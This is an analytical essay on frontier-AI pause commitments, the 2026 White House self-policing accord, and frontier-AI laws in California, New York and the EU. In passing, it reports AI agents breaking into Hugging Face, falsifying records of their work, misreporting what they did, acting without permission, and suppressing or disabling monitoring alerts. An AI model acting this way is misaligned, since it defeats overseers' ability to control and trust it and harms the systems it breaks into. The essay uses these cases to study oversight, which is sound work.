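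When each model adds danger, A still loses by pausing alone, going from −1 to −2. But the harm from the danger falls from 4 points to 2, which also benefits people outside the companies. The critics are right in this case, because a firm promise would make A pause when it otherwise wouldn't, and a clause releasing A whenever B continues would remove that benefit. The break-in at Hugging Face was a danger of this kind, because OpenAI could have prevented it by stopping its own tests, whatever its rivals did.

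The example leaves out the value of A's safety research. If that research removed more danger than A's model added, A's continued development would make everyone safer. This is possible, but Anthropic's policy includes no measurement that shows it.

A joint promise that outsiders can check would help in both cases. If one dangerous model is enough, each company prefers to pause when the other does, because a payoff of 0 is better than −1. Each needs only reliable evidence that the other has paused.

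If each model adds danger, company A can gain a point by secretly continuing while company B pauses, so the promise also needs a penalty. Suppose a company loses 2 points if an auditor catches it. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1.6 points, more than the point gained by cheating. With a 30% chance, the expected penalty is only 0.6 points, so the company still gains by cheating.

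A real agreement to pause would have to include every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model, since one developer outside it could keep the danger high. It would also need an agreed stopping point. The White House accord of 29 September provides for outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that they are to assess whether each company's internal controls work, which is different from checking that all the companies have paused.

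### What the companies did in 2026

| Decision | Trigger | Who decided | How long | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access to Mythos, from April | Mainly hacking ability | Anthropic, with a government directive in June | Access still limited in November | Not for hacking; partly for biology |
| Limited access to GPT-5.6, June | Government concern about hacking | OpenAI, at the government's request | About two weeks | No |
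| Partial pause in training, August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September | Deception and acting without permission | OpenAI | Successor released in November | Not clearly |

Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos since the first version. The government's June order also suspended Fable 5, the version with stronger filters that Anthropic had released to the public. Vetting the customers who get weaker biology filters follows from Anthropic's policy. But the policy has no threshold for hacking, so it didn't require the company to keep a powerful hacking tool from the public, and Anthropic chose to do that separately.

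The US government initiated the limits on GPT-5.6. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported on 26 June that only customers approved by the Trump administration would get the model at first. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the wider launch would follow on 9 July. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking, and its framework allows models at that level to be released with safeguards.

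The clearest test of a written pause clause came in August. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls.

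OpenAI could argue that being unable to rule out a Critical capability is different from finding one, or that it had already specified the safeguards for the work that continued. The second argument is hard to check because OpenAI didn't say how complete its stronger security requirements were by 7 August. It later wrote that it had defined them and started to put them in place in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. By 18 August it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI slowed down substantially, but it didn't halt all development of Astra.

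The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Rewriting a rule just as it starts to apply invites suspicion, though the new version could be stricter. OpenAI had already added monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

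OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. Zeff's description of the decision as a cancellation fits later events better than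 Beaumont's description of it as a delay, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

OpenAI's framework sets no capability threshold for either problem. It does require protection against misalignment when staff use a model with "High" hacking ability at large scale, so it may have supported the decision indirectly. But it had no rule against releasing a model with these faults.

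Decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can stop on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI gave up a planned release without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and it said the security work after the Hugging Face break-in brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models starting on 30 November. Its policy allows such a pause but requires one only in the two situations described earlier.

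But these were fairly easy tests. A two-week pause hurts a company far less than the open-ended one Anthropic worried about, and a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product. A harder test would be whether a company withholds a model that works well while a rival sells one just as good. Mythos comes closest because customers wanted it, but Anthropic could still sell it to customers it approved.

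The record also supports one of the critics' points, that written pause clauses explain little of what the companies did. Most decisions depended on a company's judgement or a government's request, and in the one case where a clause was clearly at issue, OpenAI carried out only part of the halt. In September, discretion led to more caution than the frameworks required, but it could just as easily lead to less.

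### Whether the changes conflict with the Seoul promise

All four companies made the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, and that promise has no exception for competition. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with it, because if a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic may continue with a model even when Anthropic's safeguards fall short of what the company recommends for the industry. Anthropic could reply that its recommendations describe an ideal and that falling short of them doesn't make a risk intolerable. But it would then need to state what level of risk is intolerable, which the Seoul text also requires. Anthropic also considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks, whereas the Seoul limit applies regardless of benefits.

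The Seoul promise conflicts with OpenAI's clause in fewer cases. OpenAI promises that an adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If a rival has already made the world much more dangerous, OpenAI's model might add little to the overall risk and still exceed the limit OpenAI set for its own models. The Seoul promise would then forbid the release, while OpenAI's clause might allow it.

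None of the four companies is known to have released a model under such an exception, so the new wording alone doesn't show that any of them broke its commitment. The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publish and explain the changes, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But this probably doesn't allow them to drop the limit itself, because the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model would then bind a company only for as long as it chose.

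## New pledges in 2026 and their deadlines

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to control their models more closely and let an outside auditor check the controls. None of the accord's four steps is a promise to pause. The companies signed after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

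The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In a document one page long, each company promises to:

1. Put "robust internal controls" on its models.
2. Monitor the models internally.
3. Work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. Set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

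The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

### How Meta's chief executive drafted the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, traces the idea to a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then consulted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who helped gather support. Two people familiar with the meeting said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. This account comes from unnamed sources, but two news organisations reported it separately.

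A company that writes its own obligations is unlikely to propose any it can't meet. The four steps can still have value, but this is a reason to look closely at what they leave unspecified.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but their companies didn't sign it. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

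President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He appears to have meant that the executives had given their word, since the accord sets no penalties and he told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". Such a promise can still have some force if a company fears that breaking it will lead to regulation, and the accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". But Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", which made the threat of regulation less credible.

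### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines for its first 65 days. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists from the White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
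| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance |

None of these deadlines had arrived by 6 December, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will meet them.

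Press accounts disagree about how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the companies only "will aim" to meet the commitments. In the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, "will aim" applies only to the board meeting, while the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards in place. The whole accord is voluntary, so no deadline in it is legally binding.

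Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the standards the auditor will check are due. The board committee may then meet on or before that due date. The first reviews can therefore confirm that a company has a team, an auditor and a standards document, but they can show very little about whether the controls work. There is no deadline for fully implementing the controls.

### What nobody has defined about the audits

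The accord resembles the way a listed company checks its accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal staff test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of the board oversees the process. American rules for financial audits also settle several questions that the accord leaves open:

| Open question about the AI audits | The rule for a listed company's accounts |
|---|---|
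| How independent is the auditor? | The board's audit committee, not management, hires the auditor, who can't also sell the company services such as bookkeeping |
| What can the auditor see? | An auditor who can't get enough evidence can refuse to give an opinion |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | Common accounting rules |
| Who can read the result? | The auditor's opinion appears in the company's annual report |
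| When must the auditor finish? | In time for the annual report, due 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends |

METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic were constrained first by limited access and then by redactions, which shows why access and publication matter. Under the accord, an auditor could face either constraint, or could report only to the board.

The lack of a shared standard may be the largest gap. The December statement refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. One company could require staff to review its agents' activity once a month, another could require a program to check every action before it happens, and both could pass their audits. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a monthly review might not have caught it until long after it ended.

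The promised controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment around "critical areas", a term that Faisal notes nobody has defined. A narrow definition could limit the controls to cybersecurity tests and leave out cases like the one in which an agent tried to break into an internal OpenAI service because it couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet.

### The task force and its demand for incident reports

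At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he named four leaders for what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

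Congress has given the task force no powers of its own, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but its members have powers in their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have kept the accord might therefore face a legal risk, even though breaking the accord carries no penalty.

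At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

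That week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate working group on the accord.

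Incident reports could be more useful than the audits in the short term, because companies have often decided for themselves what to disclose and when. But the warning doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A reporting system that covers only security breaches would miss cases like the German wiki episode, which OpenAI classed as misalignment.

Faisal reports that since the December meeting, the task force and the companies have communicated through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. A single channel is convenient for general business, but it would be a poor route for urgent reports if a company had to involve its competitors before telling the government about a break-in. It isn't clear whether incident reports will go through the Forum.

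### The accord compared with earlier promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have now joined all three rounds of commitments. xAI joined the second and third. The rounds differ as follows:

| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 16, including later signatories | 20, including later signatories | 6 |
| Testing | Before release, partly with independent experts | Before release, with thresholds for severe risks | Internal controls and monitoring |
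| Limit on risk | None | No development or release if risks stay above the thresholds | None in the four steps |
| Outside checks | Experts take part in some tests | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An independent auditor assesses the controls |
| Responsibility within the company | Support for safety teams | Particular people responsible for safety | A monitoring team and a board committee |
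| Models that enter other systems | A danger to test for | Covered only if a company's thresholds include it | A promise to work to prevent it |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Not named in the four steps |
| Publication | What models can and can't do | A safety framework | None in the four steps |
| Sharing information about risks | With companies and governments | With companies and governments | Incident reports, which the task force asked for separately |
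| Deadlines | None | A framework by February 2025 | Five, added in December |

The most important addition is the auditor, since nobody had the job of checking the 2023 or 2024 promises. An auditor with good access could settle questions that researchers had to leave open, such as how well a company protects its model weights. The accord doesn't mention weight security, but a company could include it among its internal controls.

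The promise about unintended access is also more specific than anything in the earlier rounds. It covers internal models as well as released ones, which matters because the worst incidents of the summer happened during internal tests.

The accord's main omission is that it doesn't say what a company must do after a bad audit result. If an auditor found that a company couldn't control its strongest model, the report would go to a board committee, but the accord wouldn't require the committee to stop the model's training or release. The Seoul promise would require the company to stop if the risk exceeded its own threshold. That promise still stands, but four of the six companies have weakened or dropped the pause clauses that put it into practice.

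Judging by the Seoul commitments, the companies will probably meet most of the new deadlines. All six published the safety framework they had promised, although xAI did so late. Hiring an auditor and forming a team are easier than writing a framework. Meeting the December deadlines would therefore be weak evidence that the accord is working. If a published audit criticised a company and the company then changed what it did, that would be much stronger evidence.

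### Supporters and critics

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord to Rugaber and colleagues as a balance between regulation and the freedom companies need both to innovate and to invent better safety methods. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Zuckerberg himself described it as "a start" rather than the only thing the industry would ever do.

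Critics object to relying on the companies' goodwill. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that incidents like the summer's break-ins will have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

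OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't show that officials will be lenient with OpenAI, but outsiders have more reason to want published audits when an administration supervises its supporters' companies without a law that sets out its duties.

The two sides disagree more about what should back up audits than about audits themselves. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need either binding enforcement or federal oversight. One possible route is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its members. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies set one up for safety and security standards.

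Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows the model from finance. American stockbrokers answer to an industry body called FINRA, which can fine or expel them from the business. It has that power because the law requires most brokers to join and the commission supervises FINRA. An AI body without similar backing could fill a gap by writing common standards, but a company could leave when the standards became inconvenient.

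The supporters' best argument is that the companies can hire auditors long before Congress could pass a major law. Lawmakers could then learn from early audits which requirements are practical, but only if the reports are published rather than shown only to a company's directors.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, the day after the task force set its deadlines, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles on AI. The principles came from a meeting he had convened in September at Dumfries House in Scotland and from confidential talks that followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, ran the talks.

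Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, and developers should make models "safe, honest and transparent by design". Humans should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The principles cover work, education and the fair sharing of AI's benefits, which the American accord's four steps leave out.

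LaCasse describes the companies as signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to contributors to the text, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame human values and limits that can guide choices about AI.

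The principles are closer to a statement of values than to a commitment that someone could audit. An auditor can check whether a company has hired a monitoring team by 31 December, but would need an agreed standard to check whether its models serve human dignity. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice, starting by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

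## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

A company's safety framework gains legal force when a law requires the company to publish and follow it. California was the first American state to pass such a law. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks state law, and the Attorney General can sue.

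Under SB 53, a company still writes most of its framework's content. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, weight security and the internal use of models, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field.

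*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this division of labour. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, and government bodies then verify what they claim. The law is also meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so the report isn't entirely an outsider's view.

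### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the role outsiders played in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If it changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

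Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event.
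- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The text has no rule for counting violations, so one badly handled release might count as one violation or several.

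Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 also included annual audits, starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law does not require them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

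### A break-in that OpenAI didn't have to report

The law's definition of an incident proved too narrow in its first major test. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state emergency official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth kind of incident comes closest to covering this case, because OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their work. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is open to question, since OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of its own staff. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would still have had to show that the deception clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

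A later disclosure fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes these as deployed agents, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. Outsiders can't readily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

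Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law, which was meant to generate evidence, had by then been in effect for seven months.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to revise it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

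New York's revision of the RAISE Act brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk notes that large developers must publish frameworks and follow them.

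New York's law differs in two useful ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), although a short deadline helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could specify what a framework must contain without passing another law.

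Illinois has become the third state with a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties directly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they meet them. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate and secure these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

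Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes its own framework and gives it to the European Commission's AI Office. The signatory has to publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore see less than in California, although the regulator sees more.

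The code also sets more detailed deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in would more plausibly have qualified under these terms, since they don't require an injury. But the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers an unreleased research model.

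The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code:

| Position on the code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Meta's Joel Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI accused the EU of "overreach" in the code's other chapters, according to TechInformed.

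A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must demonstrate compliance in another way. It also loses the legal certainty that signatories get (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

### The three laws compared

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
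| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | A framework and other disclosures | Under the code, summaries where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
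| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for the duties, 2 August 2026 for fines |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force, with no reported penalty | Not yet in force | In force, with fines available for four months |

The EU's penalties are by far the largest. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, whereas California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum.

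### Complaints and enforcement

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them.

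OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

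Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI published its own interpretation of the rule only when it released the model, in the model's safety report.

SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not for breaking a framework. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on what its framework required. The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating, so the dispute was never publicly resolved.

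In July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in appeared to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out risk assessments for its Astra models.

In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in, and at the end of September he served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and accused the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

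According to Boone, the main claims are that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive. A state can bring such claims without a special AI law. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, whereas SB 53's only penalty for breaking a framework is a fine. The most serious legal action over the summer's incidents may therefore depend more on older laws than on California's frontier AI law.

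OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the claims. OpenAI's own record of warnings from late May on gives some support to the charge that it could have foreseen the attack.

Federal enforcement is less advanced. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

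### Whether the laws reward vague promises

A law that enforces only what companies choose to promise can penalise the company that wrote its framework more carefully. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If each releases a model that completes 25%, with identical protections, the first has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably not broken its own.

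SB 53 also makes it easy for a company to change its promises. The company has 30 days to publish and justify a revision, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The law also seems to let a company relax a rule, release a model and then publish the change. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

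If this incentive were strong, frameworks should have become vaguer as the laws approached or took effect. The changes already described give a mixed result:

| Date | Change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets itself adjust requirements if a rival is less careful | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic widens its exceptions | Weaker |
| January 2026 | *SB 53 takes effect* | |
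| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its general promise to pause | Weaker |
| May 2026 | OpenAI adds manipulation and loss of control to the risks it covers | Broader |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its higher biology threshold | More specific |

Two of the three weaker promises date from before Newsom signed SB 53. The EU AI Act was already law by then, so the companies could have been preparing for it, but they attributed the changes to competition, which would have had the same effect without legislation. The two changes in May 2026 also go against the prediction. OpenAI wrote its addition to show how it meets the Californian and European laws. SB 53 requires a framework to address loss of control, so the law may have broadened what OpenAI covers.

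The revisions therefore don't show that the laws caused companies to retreat from firm promises. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is better evidence that the laws give them an incentive to do so, because ambiguous wording, which could embarrass a company when its framework was only a voluntary policy, became the company's legal defence under SB 53.

Regulators could reduce the incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail. SB 53 penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so the Attorney General could argue that a framework without usable thresholds doesn't qualify. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. New York's new office could set the required level of detail in its rules.

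### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. California enacted SB 53 a few months later, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court ruling, an agency with authority over the subject, or a new act of Congress.

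The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested in September 2025 that it might use its powers to override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this in a letter, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that in February 2026 Bonta also warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, given its past gridlock over data protection and AI.

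SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may accept a company's compliance with an equally strict federal reporting system instead of with its own. No such federal law exists. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory.

### Self-regulation or mandatory rules

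The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. It prefers mandatory transparency, which holds companies to their own commitments and leaves technical choices to them. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

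Cost is another argument against detailed rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it by requiring companies to monitor models during development and secure them better. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established firms. The objection is weaker while the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would matter if lawmakers lowered that limit. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

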